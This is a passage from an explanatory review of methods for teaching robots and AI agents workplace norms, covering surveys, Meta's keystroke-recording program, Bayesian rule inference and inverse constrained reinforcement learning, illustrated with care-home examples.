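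It may have helped that the researchers did not let the algorithm give a positive value to any tile except the goal. Without that limit, it could have concluded that people walked back and forth because they enjoy standing on purple tiles. A robot in the care home could make the same kind of mistake. If a nurse tapped the television twice to draw attention to it, the robot might learn that trays require two taps. Whoever collects demonstrations should therefore record whether the demonstrator was teaching.

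### Asking people what the rule is

Asking people about rules is quick and can cover situations that a robot might wait years to observe, but how well it works depends on the form of the question. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a cave and a restaurant, and gave them a minute to type what one is supposed to do there or not allowed to do. They listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per place on average. Agreement fell quickly, from 77% for the most widely shared norm to under 20% for the tenth.

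In a second study, 100 people only had to say whether a given norm applied to a picture. More than 90% recognised the requirements of the place shown, and about half wrongly accepted requirements from other places. They did worse with prohibitions. About 80% recognised the local ones, but about 70% also accepted prohibitions that other participants had named for other places. Participants in the first study had also listed fewer prohibitions than requirements. This is a problem for designers who want robots to learn what not to do, because people are least reliable about prohibitions.

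In the first study, norms also overlapped between places more than the early figure of 95% belonging to a single scene suggests. Among the ten most widely shared norms for each of eight places, 87.5% of requirements were unique to one place, but only 46% of prohibitions were. A robot could therefore probably apply many prohibitions in more than one place. Malle and colleagues intended such answers only as a starting set, to be combined with training manuals and interviews and then corrected using people's feedback on the machine's proposed actions.

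Larger collections of stated rules already exist, such as the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry. Li and colleagues also mention NormBank, which arranges norms by social and cultural setting. Such a collection is good evidence of what its contributors consider normal, and it covers rude or dangerous acts that nobody should have to commit to teach a robot. It doesn't show whether the contributors follow these rules themselves, or whether this care home's residents would agree with them. Observing the residents shows what they do, but not what they consider normal, and it doesn't cover rude or dangerous acts unless someone commits them. Where a stated rule conflicts with local behaviour, a designer has good reason to ask the staff about it.

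### Recording employees

In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it would start recording how they use their computers, according to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. A program called the Model Capability Initiative would record mouse movements and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and take occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted its AI agents to get better at ordinary computer use, such as choosing from menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesman said that the company would not use the data to assess performance and had safeguards for sensitive content, but did not specify which content Meta would exclude.

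Meta's US employees could not opt out of having their clicks and keystrokes tracked to train AI agents. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* notes that staff agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join, and Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* adds that US employers may generally monitor staff if they give notice. But agreeing to device monitoring is weak consent to the new purpose of training AI. In The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, the legal scholar Valerio De Stefano warned that the practice would probably break European data protection law.

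Staff objected that the program could capture passwords, immigration papers and credit card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce from 20 May. By early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition, and Meta began letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, as Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. The petition later passed 1,800 signatures.

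Then an engineer found that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. By 22 June, Meta was halting the collection (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). In September, it described the program as suspended rather than cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). It is unclear whether the data was useful. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, a manager said in July that Meta had not trained its latest models on it, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said that month that it had been more useful than expected.

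Clicks and keystrokes are good evidence of how people operate a menu but poor evidence of norms, since a log that shows a manager opening a colleague's file does not show whether the colleague minded. Bosworth also wanted agents to learn from the times when staff corrected them, which would be closer to learning from sanctions. But employees express most of their disapproval of one another in messages and conversations, so the most useful records for learning a workplace's norms are also the ones that staff have most reason to keep private.

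### Whose behaviour is missing, and what watching changes

Pausing the recorder protects people, but it also removes particular kinds of work from the data. If staff pause it whenever they handle medical or immigration papers, the data will contain few examples of how they treat confidential documents. If the program becomes optional, the data will come from volunteers, who may be less strict about privacy than their colleagues. A model trained on US staff alone may also learn habits that colleagues abroad don't share. And since people avoid some options altogether, there will be no data on how those would have turned out.

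Power also affects who gets recorded. In Bussewitz's *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), Wilneida Negrón of the workers' organisation Coworker says that employers often try more intrusive data collection on the workers with the least power in the labour market. Those workers may comply with rules they had no part in making. The same article describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. If she complied, later records of her work would reflect her managers' target, which a learner could easily mistake for a norm among pharmacists.

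People change what they do when they know that a machine will learn from it, even if nobody tells them to. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Some players knew that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these players held out more for a fair share, even when it cost them money and they would not benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university.

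The researchers did not ask about motives, so it is uncertain why people changed their behaviour. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the setting may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The change is an error in the data for someone who wants to predict how people split money, but it may help someone who wants to learn a norm of fairness, since people may show the standard they approve of more clearly when training a machine than in their everyday conduct.

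Participants who had trained the AI also kept to their new behaviour when Treiman and colleagues invited them back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Recordings made after a project is announced may therefore never show how a group used to act. Designers who need to know this could ask staff for permission to use records from before the project began, such as rotas and meeting minutes.

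## Inferring the rule by weighing candidate rules against what people do

A single observation rarely excludes a candidate rule, because people sometimes break rules or take detours for private reasons. Bayesian inference therefore gives each candidate a probability instead of crossing candidates off a list. It raises or lowers that probability according to how well the candidate predicted what people did.

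### Two corridors

Suppose two corridors lead from the care home's kitchen to the laundry. Walking the short one takes 4 points of time and effort, and walking the long one takes 6. The robot has to infer whether a rule forbids using the short one. Before it has observed anyone, it gives such a rule a probability of 1%, called its prior.

The robot also needs to know how often people would take the long corridor with and without a rule. Under noisily rational choice, the probability of an option falls exponentially as its cost rises:

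P(long | no rule) = e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

If there is a rule, suppose that people follow it on 95% of walks, so P(long | rule) = 0.95. The robot now sees somebody take the long corridor. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a long walk with a rule in force by the total probability of a long walk:

P(rule | long) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.12) ≈ 0.07

This 7% becomes the prior for the next walk. The calculation is quicker with odds, the probability that the rule exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each long walk multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.12, or about 8, and each short walk multiplies them by 0.05/0.88, or about 1/18.

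| What the robot has seen | Odds that the rule exists | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 long walk | 0.08 | 7% |
| 2 long walks | 0.64 | 39% |
| 3 long walks | 5.1 | 84% |
| 4 long walks | 41 | 98% |
| 5 long walks | 325 | 99.7% |
| 5 long walks, then 1 short | 18 | 95% |

One short walk does not refute the rule, because people break rules now and then. A second short walk would lower the robot's belief in the rule to about 51%. The prior matters less than one might expect, since a robot that started at 0.1% would need only about one more long walk to reach the same belief.

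The number of walks the robot needs to see depends on how inconvenient the detour is. If the corridors were equally inconvenient, people without a rule would take the long one half the time, and the robot would need 15 long walks instead of 5 to pass 99%. If the long corridor had an inconvenience of 10, two would be enough. People who put up with a large inconvenience provide strong evidence of a rule, as long as the robot is right about what inconveniences them.

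Language models do not always revise their beliefs this way. In one trial by Li and colleagues, a model observed 173 compliant moves that contradicted its belief about the norm, but it revised that belief only after breaking the norm itself.

### One person's taste or everyone's rule

One nurse might have taken all five long walks because she likes the view of the garden. Suppose one person in ten has such a taste and takes the long corridor on 95% of walks, whether or not there is a rule. Five long walks by one nurse are then only about ten times as likely with a rule as without one, because without a rule there is still a 10% chance that she likes the garden. Belief in the rule rises from 1% to about 9%. More long walks by her would not raise it further, because they are equally likely whether she is following a rule or enjoying the view.

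If there is no rule and five different people each take the long corridor once, every one of them must either like the garden or have been careless. Without a rule, each person has a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.12, or about 0.20, of going the long way. The probability that all five do is about 0.0003, compared with 0.77 if there is a rule. Belief in the rule rises from 1% to about 96% after the same number of walks.

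A norm applies to everyone in the group, so each person's behaviour is evidence about it, whereas one nurse's behaviour is weak evidence of what another nurse likes. Pooling observations from many people does not help if they all have the same private reason for what they do. If the short corridor smells of bleach, for example, everyone may avoid it without any rule. A robot therefore needs other tests to tell norms from habits, preferences and mistakes.

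### Trays and litter

People seem to make inferences of this kind themselves. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tested this with two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and can return the tray or leave it. Casey, who has been watching, can then say nothing or ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery may drop crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy may ask Avery to pick it up.

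The model has five parts, each with two possible values: whether the norm exists, what the actor wants, what the observer wants, what the actor does, and whether the observer objects. Tan and Ong compared three ideas about how these parts connect. In the first, a norm changes both what people want and, separately, what they do. In the second, it changes what they do but not what they want. In the third, it affects what they do only by changing what they want.

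Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States online. Some estimated how likely the norm and the desires were to begin with, and how likely each action would be if the norm did or did not exist. About 50 others per story estimated how likely the norm and the desires were after seeing what the characters did. The researchers fed the first set of answers into each model, used Bayes' rule to calculate what people ought to conclude, and compared this with the second set. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match. The last two rows are simplified models that leave out norms or desires.

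| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norm affects desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norm affects actions only | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norm affects actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires without a norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm without desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, people thought the norm was less likely to exist after the actor broke it, and more likely again after the observer objected. They were combining evidence from two people in different roles, as a Bayesian learner would.

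The experiment is less decisive about which model people have in mind. Tan and Ong favour the first, which had the best average. It also fits the other answers, since participants expected a norm to change what people want, and to change what people do even when their desires stayed the same. In the litter story, the estimate of the norm from the model in which norms work only through desires stayed too high after Avery dropped the paper, because that model attributed the littering mainly to Avery's wish to litter. In the tray story, however, a model with no norm did as well as the favoured one. Each correlation also seems to compare only eight average judgements, so a gap of 0.03 may mean very little.

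The norms were also familiar. Many participants were sure of them before any character acted, so seeing characters comply could raise their confidence only a little. Tan and Ong recommended repeating the test in a setting so alien that people have no idea what the norms are, which is closer to a newcomer's position.

### Odds against there being no norm

The corridor example has one candidate rule, but a real newcomer must weigh many. Several may be in force at once, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. Two candidates may also have the same effect. If only two doors lead out of a room, forbidding the left one amounts to requiring the right one.

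Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, avoid this difficulty by comparing each candidate separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | candidate) / P(observation | no norms)

Their simulated agents move between the nodes of a network, like people moving between rooms in a building. A candidate rule may apply to a room regardless of where the agent has been ("never enter the linen room"), to the room entered immediately after another ("from the kitchen, go straight to the washbasins"), or to any room entered later ("after the sickroom, never enter the kitchen"). Each type can require or forbid entering a room. The learner checks every possible rule of these types against two kinds of evidence.

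Sanctions are the more powerful kind of evidence. Cranefield and colleagues assumed a 99% chance that somebody sees a violation, a 99% chance that whoever sees it reacts, and a 1% chance that somebody punishes a step for reasons unrelated to any norm. With these settings, a sanction on a step that a candidate rule forbids multiplies that rule's odds by about 98. If nobody reacts to such a step, the odds fall to about a fiftieth of their previous value. Real groups react less reliably, which weakens the evidence from a missing reaction far more than the evidence from a sanction. At the 54% rate from Milgram's waiting lines, a sanction would multiply the odds by about 54.

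The other kind of evidence is the route a person did not take. The method assumes that the learner knows where the walker is going and which routes lead there. If three of four routes pass through the linen room and the walker takes the fourth, the odds of a rule against the linen room roughly quadruple. If only one of the four passes through it, avoiding it multiplies the odds by 1.3. Cranefield and colleagues treated all routes to a goal as equally attractive, so a long detour counted for no more than a short one. They expected the method to learn faster if it accounted for the effort each route takes, as in the corridor example.

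Earlier methods relied on either sanctions or regular behaviour as evidence of a norm. Savarimuthu and colleagues looked for what preceded sanctions, an approach that does not work well where people mostly obey. Oren and Meneguzzi's method, first presented in 2013 in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, looked for situations that people always avoid or always bring about. Its basic form could not easily handle people who occasionally break a norm.

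Cranefield and colleagues compared all three in a random network of 35 nodes, repeating each test 50 times. The table gives results after 20 observations. The first figure in each cell is precision, here the share of the learner's own routes that obeyed the true norms. The second is recall, the share of permitted routes that the learner would use.

| How often the observed agents disregarded the norms | Bayesian | Sanctions only | Avoided situations |
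|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The older methods inferred so many false norms that they ruled out nearly every permitted route. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the true norms came from the same set of forms that it searched. Its results in the bottom row are still notable, because the routes of agents who disregard the norms reveal nothing about those norms. The method was presumably relying on sanctions.

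A precision of 65% is too low for a care home, since about one route in three would break a norm. The summary of Cranefield's talk, *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, gives a range of 70% to 99% for norm-compliant behaviour in simulations, and it is unclear why the figures differ. The value of sanctions is also uncertain. When agents disregarded the norms 30% of the time, sanctions raised precision and lowered recall, but the paper concludes that they improve recall.

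Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield later applied the method outside simulations, to sequences of political events between pairs of countries, in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020). Nobody has a list of the true norms of international politics, so it is much harder than in a simulation to tell whether such a learner is right.

### Several norms at once

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) combines norm learning with planning. A Markov game models several agents who share an environment. Each agent has its own reward, and every action can change the situation for all of them. In a norm-augmented Markov game, each agent also has beliefs about which norms the others follow.

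The game took place in an orchard beside a river. Agents earned a point for each apple they ate, and apples grew back faster where more were left. The river gradually became polluted, which slowed regrowth until an agent cleaned it. Each agent had its own marked territory in the orchard, and its appearance showed whether it was a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

Norms took two forms. A prohibition names a set of actions and a result that they must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. An obligation names a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must have cleaned it within 20 steps. Either kind, written ν, works as a test of an agent's history h, where ν(h) is 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 if it has not. The agent then tries to maximise

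R′ = R − Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(h)

where R is its ordinary reward, P(ν) is its belief that the norm exists, C(ν) is the cost it attaches to breaking it, and the sum runs over all candidates. It differs from the reward that Li and colleagues used because the penalty shrinks when the agent is unsure of the norm.

Beliefs change in the same way as in the corridor:

new P(ν) ∝ P(what the others did | ν) × old P(ν)

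The learner calculates the middle term by working out how it would plan in another agent's place if rule ν were in force, and assuming that the agent's choices are noisily rational.

Oldenburg and Tan generated 68 candidate norms and gave each a prior probability of 5%. Any combination of them might be in force, so there are 2⁶⁸, or about 300 billion billion, possible sets. They kept a probability for every candidate, whereas some other methods look for a single set of constraints that makes the observed behaviour most likely. They updated each probability as though that norm were the only one in force. This shortcut, called a mean-field approximation, reduces the work to 68 small updates.

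An agent that is unsure about a norm still has to act. With thresholding, it obeys every norm whose probability is at least 95% and ignores the rest. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again. In the corridor, a robot that is 84% sure of the rule would ignore it under thresholding and follow it 84% of the time under sampling.

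Thresholding is steadier, and sampling lets an agent try out norms it is unsure of. Both are substitutes for weighing the possible losses directly, as the formula for R′ would. If the robot lost 50 points for breaking the corridor rule and 2 for taking the detour, it should take the detour once its belief in the rule passed 4%. With a threshold of 95%, it would have used the short corridor until it saw the fourth long walk. It would also have gone back to the short corridor after seeing somebody else use it once, because its belief would have fallen to 94.9%.

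### Learning, turnover and convergence

In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps, with 13 runs for each condition. When five norms were in force, it became at least 95% sure of 83% of them on average. Methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions of steps. But this learner started with a fairly accurate model of its environment and a list that contained all five norms, and a robot in a new workplace may have neither.

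The learner also accepted roughly nine false norms alongside about four real ones, so only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. When one norm was in force, the share was 6%. Some of the mistakes came from the environment. Because others cleaned the river regularly, nobody was ever seen moving while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner inferred that moving was forbidden then. Other mistakes came from the shortcut of updating each candidate norm separately. If a norm applies above 30% pollution, cleaning at 45% also fits a candidate that applies above 40%. Evaluating the two together would show that one explains the evidence and the other adds nothing, but the learner accepted both.

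The learner missed one true norm for a different reason. It treated failure to fulfil an obligation as evidence that the obligation did not exist. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but this meant running after the cleaner, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in this norm was only 40%.

False prohibitions can cause problems even though they only make a robot cautious. A newly arrived robot that believes in nine of them could be of little use, and colleagues who watch it may wonder whether they have missed a rule.

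With all five norms in force, agents collected more reward in total and fewer fields dried out. Cleaning the river helped most. The prohibition on eating apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because nobody got to eat the apples it saved.

To test whether norms outlast the agents who hold them, Oldenburg and Tan ran a population of six agents, two in each role, three of whom knew the norms at the start. Whenever an agent reached the end of its lifespan, a novice with a low prior for every norm replaced it. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations could disappear even with lifespans of 600. A prohibition applied to everyone, so a novice could learn it from five others, while an obligation attached to a role, which left only one other agent to learn from. Sampling also weakened obligations, because an agent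 halfway through one might draw a new set of norms without it and give up, which taught the others that it didn't matter. Eventually, even agents who had known the obligations forgot them.

In the last experiment, three agents started with no norms, but each assumed that the others might be following some. Over 300 steps, they agreed on several. Many were silly rules, such as not moving while facing east, which seems to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs. Oldenburg and Tan attributed this to the agents' built-in reluctance to break any norm they believed in, and expected that agents that chose strategically which norms to follow would develop more useful ones.

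The agents in these experiments did not punish one another. Their designers gave them a preference for complying with norms, which cannot be done with human colleagues. The results therefore concern how agents can learn what a norm is, and give no evidence about why people would follow it.

### Whose mug is it?

Often the robot knows a rule and lacks the fact that the rule depends on. If it knows that it must not throw away other people's belongings and somebody stops it from throwing away a mug, it can infer that the mug belongs to someone. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that does this with Bayes' rule:

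P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose each of three people has an independent 25% chance of owning the mug. The probability that at least one of them owns it is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. If the robot learns that it may not throw the mug away, the probability that any given person owns it rises to 0.25/0.58, or 43%. But if the mug is red and another rule already forbids throwing away anything red, the probabilities stay at 25%, because the colour is enough to explain the prohibition.

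The system learns the rules differently, from people telling it that a particular action on a particular object is forbidden or allowed. It then searches for conditions, such as an owner or a colour, that cover the forbidden cases but not the allowed ones. It also accepts rules that people state outright and narrows them if they conflict with earlier examples.

When someone says no to a robot's action, the robot may be wrong about the rule or about who owns the object. Tan and colleagues wanted to weigh both possibilities together but had no principled way to set a prior over rules, so they used a heuristic. If more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with the current rules, the system looks for new ones. Otherwise, it assumes the rules are right and revises its beliefs about owners.

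In simulation, the system was tested on 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five each, and the other five had no owner. The system had to learn three rules: don't throw away anything that has an owner, don't pick up anything that belongs to the second person, and don't collect anything red. When the system had instructions for every block and knew for certain who owned each one, its rules were right in 99.5% of cases. With instructions for a quarter of the blocks, they were right in 79% of cases. A system that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58%. When the robot had to throw away everything it was allowed to and learn from corrections as it went, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a system that could not learn.

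Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. When a user objected that a red block was his, the robot left his other red blocks alone too, and later refused to throw one away for a second user. When the second user claimed to own that block, the robot threw it away. A human colleague might have asked the first user, but this system had no way to judge whether a claim was false. It also learned only from what people told it about its own actions, so it could not have learned the same rules by watching how people treated each other's things.

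### Telling ignorance from disagreement

A robot may give a rule a probability of 50% because it has no evidence about it, or because it has a lot of evidence that is evenly split. The robot should observe more in the first case, but this may not help in the second. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, distinguish the two cases with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence that does not need a prior.

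A norm in their system has a context, an action, a label (obligatory, forbidden or permissible) and an interval [α, β]. The lower number, α, is the support for the norm, and the upper number, β, is 1 minus the support against it. A learner with no evidence starts at [0, 1]. In a simplified version, each new piece of evidence counts for a fixed share of the total, say a tenth. If one person indicates that talking is allowed in the library, the interval becomes [0.1, 1]. If the next indicates that it isn't, the interval becomes [0.09, 0.9]. The interval narrows with each piece of evidence, for or against, and its centre moves towards the majority view.

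Sarathy and colleagues tested this with people's answers about what is allowed in a library and a boardroom. They gave the answers to two simulated agents as if the agents were walking from one room to the other. One agent always had its correct location, while the other's location became uncertain near the boardroom door.

| Is it permissible? | Share of people who said yes | Agent sure of its location | Agent unsure at the door |
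|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

The first agent's intervals contain the true share wherever there is one, and it correctly draws no conclusion about drinking in the library. The second agent's intervals for talking are narrower but wrong, because it counted answers from near the door as evidence about both rooms. This gave it more data, but some of that data was about the wrong place. Narrow intervals therefore don't show that a learner has judged its context correctly.

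This test used people's stated opinions as evidence. For real observations, Sarathy and colleagues suggest treating what a person does as that person's endorsement of a norm. Someone talking in the library would then count as endorsing talking there, even if everyone nearby was glaring. A Bayesian learner handles this better because it can allow for people breaking an existing rule.

### When the right rule isn't on the list

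A Bayesian learner can only choose among the candidate rules it has. Suppose that the short corridor is barred after lunch, when residents are asleep, but the robot considers only "always barred" and "no rule". It sees five long walks after lunch and five short ones in the morning. The short walks are such strong evidence against "always barred" that its probability drops from 1% to about 0.02%, and the robot becomes nearly certain that there is no rule. If the robot had also considered "barred after lunch", with a prior of 1%, the same ten walks would have raised its probability to 99.7%.

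The robot's certainty does not reveal the problem, because it measures only how the candidates compare with one another. A designer can also check how well the winning candidate predicts the data. With no rule, about one walk in ten should be long, but the robot saw five. This poor fit suggests that a candidate is missing, though it does not show which one.

One remedy is to consider many more candidate rules. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, describe possible norms with a grammar, a set of rules for building long conditions out of short ones. Their program searches these norms at random, favouring those that fit the observations, rather than listing them all. It identified norms effectively in a simulated task with a robot arm. Designers still have to put the right concepts into the grammar, since a program without a concept of time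 could never find a rule that applies "after lunch". A larger set of candidates also contains more false rules that happen to fit, and Oldenburg and Tan's learner ended up with about nine false rules from only 68 candidates.

### When the others are new as well

The learner also assumes that everyone it watches already knows the rules. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that this may be wrong, but without this assumption a learner would have to infer what each person believes about the norms before it could infer the norms. *Reading the Room* (2026) makes the same assumption with language models. A newcomer agent is prompted to infer what each of the others believes the norm to be, but is also told that they know the norm.

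In a workplace with agency staff, visitors and new residents, many people don't know the rule. Suppose newcomers choose corridors as if there were no rule, while the robot assumes 95% compliance from everybody. If newcomers make a third of the walks, the robot's belief in the rule still rises, but at about a quarter of the usual rate. If they make more than about 45%, that belief tends to fall, and the robot will eventually conclude that no rule exists. It could avoid this by giving more weight to the people who have been there longest, if it can identify them.

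Several robots learning from one another could make the opposite mistake. One robot takes the long corridor as a precaution. A second sees this, assumes the first has a reason, and does the same. The first then counts the second's choice as further evidence of a rule. In this way, Oldenburg and Tan's agents could come to agree on norms that none of them started with. A care home that bought three such robots might find them all avoiding a corridor that no person had told them to avoid. It would help if the robots learned only from people, not from one another.

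## Inferring limits from what people avoid

If a carer walks round the common room when crossing it would be quicker, and her errand doesn't explain the detour, there may be a limit on where she can walk. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods based on this inference. The learner is given a goal, usually as a reward function, and recordings of people pursuing it. It then infers which actions or places they treat as off limits. A Bayesian learner weighs rules that somebody has proposed, but these methods mostly search the setting itself for places and actions that people would have used more if nothing had stopped them.

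Most of these methods take the goal as known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is because many combinations of goals and limits would account for the same behaviour. The carer may be avoiding forbidden floor, or she may like the longer walk. Assuming a known goal is reasonable for many errands, because a goal like "Take this tray to the common room quickly" is much easier to write down than a list of everything not to do on the way.

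### From detours to forbidden places

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a method that several later ones extend.

1. It starts with a model of the errand that leaves out the unknown limits. A general model of driving, for example, might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h, although the road in question has a limit of 100 km/h.
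2. It gives every possible path ξ a probability that rises with its reward, P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^R over all possible paths. This is noisily rational choice applied to whole paths.
3. Forbidding a region removes every path that crosses it, so Z shrinks and the remaining paths become more likely. If the removed paths had a share q of the probability, each remaining path becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely. N recordings that all avoid the region become (1/(1 − q))^N times as likely.
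4. Among the single places, actions and features that no recording touches, it forbids the one with the largest q. It then recalculates the probabilities and repeats the step.
5. It stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

Without the last two steps, the method would forbid everything that nobody did, because that always gives the highest likelihood. Checking every combination of constraints would take far too long, so the program chooses them greedily, one at a time. Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen constraints remove at least about 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

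Their stopping rule measures misfit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted path frequencies exactly match the recorded ones. A new constraint that removes a fraction q of the remaining probability lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − q). With their preferred threshold of 0.1, a constraint therefore has to remove nearly a tenth of the remaining probability to be added.

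Suppose carers want to get from the kitchen to the linen room quickly. Without any rules, the model predicts that 40% of trips will cross in front of the television, 30% will go through the lounge, 28% will pass behind the armchairs and 2% will go through the garden. In ten recordings, every carer passes behind the armchairs.

| Round | Likeliest way that nobody took | Share of expected trips | The ten recordings would become | Fall in misfit | Result |
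|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In front of the television | 40% | (1/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 165 times as likely | 0.51 | Forbidden |
| 2 | Through the lounge | 50% | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely | 0.69 | Forbidden |
| 3 | Through the garden | 7% | About twice as likely | 0.07 | Program stops |

The lounge's share rises from 30% to 50% in the second round because the model no longer predicts that anyone will cross in front of the television.

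The ten trips are 165 times as likely if the rule exists, but the odds that it exists also depend on how plausible it was beforehand. The method treats all constraints as equally plausible. With a prior of 1%, the probability of the rule would be only about 63% after the same ten trips. The stopping rule also ignores the number of recordings. It would forbid the first two ways after a single trip behind the armchairs, although 60% of carers would avoid the television on any one trip even without a rule. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the method inferred more false constraints when it had few recordings.

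If a single carer walks in front of the television, the program cannot learn a rule against it, because such a rule would give that recording a probability of zero, however many detours other people make. The staff who crossed on 3 trips in 100 would therefore have taught the robot that crossing is allowed. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the program can learn a rule only if nobody breaks it in any recording, and suggest relaxing this requirement in later work.

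### Sixteen people and an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on people, which is rare in this field. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room to a fixed goal, with an obstacle in the way. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the volunteers' preferences from walks without the obstacle. The program correctly inferred from the walks with the obstacle that something blocked the middle of the room. It missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three free ones.

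This evidence is encouraging but limited, because everybody walks round an obstacle, whereas people sometimes break norms, and the test did not have to deal with that problem. The design is still a useful model for a care home. Trips made with the television off could show which routes carers prefer, and trips made with it on could show what they avoid out of consideration for the residents.

### Learning the limits with a neural network

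Scobee and Sastry's program needs a finite list of places and actions, and an exact model of what each action does. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) removed both requirements. Its neural network takes a situation and an action and produces a number ζ, which is near 1 if the action seems allowed and near 0 if it seems forbidden. Training alternates between two stages. First, a simulated agent learns to do the task as well as it can within the current limits. Then the network lowers ζ for steps that the agent takes and the demonstrators don't, and raises it for steps in the recordings. An additional term in the training objective pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

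In one example, a lion is on the shorter of two bridges. The simulator does not include the lion, so the agent takes the short bridge. The demonstrators take the long one, and the network learns to forbid the short one without learning why.

The main experiments used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which move backwards more easily than forwards. The demonstrators, however, never went more than 3 units behind the starting line. The method learned this limit well enough for its robots to match the demonstrators' performance. An adapted imitation method did equally well, so this test alone gives little reason to prefer the new method.

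The difference between the methods appeared when Anwar and colleagues applied the limits learned from Ant to two other robots, one of them an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the robots with limits from the new method performed as well as the demonstrators. The limits from the two comparison methods also prevented every violation, but they were so restrictive that the robots got less reward than robots with no limits. Counting only violations would have made all three methods look equally good.

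Training can still go wrong where the agent's paths overlap with people's, because the network receives contradictory corrections about the same steps. Liu and colleagues report that this slows training and can lead the network to mark safe situations as forbidden. They describe a remedy by Peng and Billard, who first pick out the reliably forbidden steps, then train the network only on those and the recordings.

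Anwar and colleagues' formula also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's method to uncertain results by estimating both what the demonstrator avoids and how much risk they accept. For example, a carer with a bowl of soup might walk past a sleeping resident if the chance of a spill is 1%, but not if it is 10%.

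### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint allows no violations, while a soft constraint allows some. The usual way to write both is

expected total of c(s, a) over a trip ≤ ε

where c is the cost of taking action a in situation s, and ε is a budget. If crossing in front of the television costs 1 and everything else costs nothing, a budget of zero forbids crossing altogether. A budget of 0.03 fits staff who cross on 3 trips in 100.

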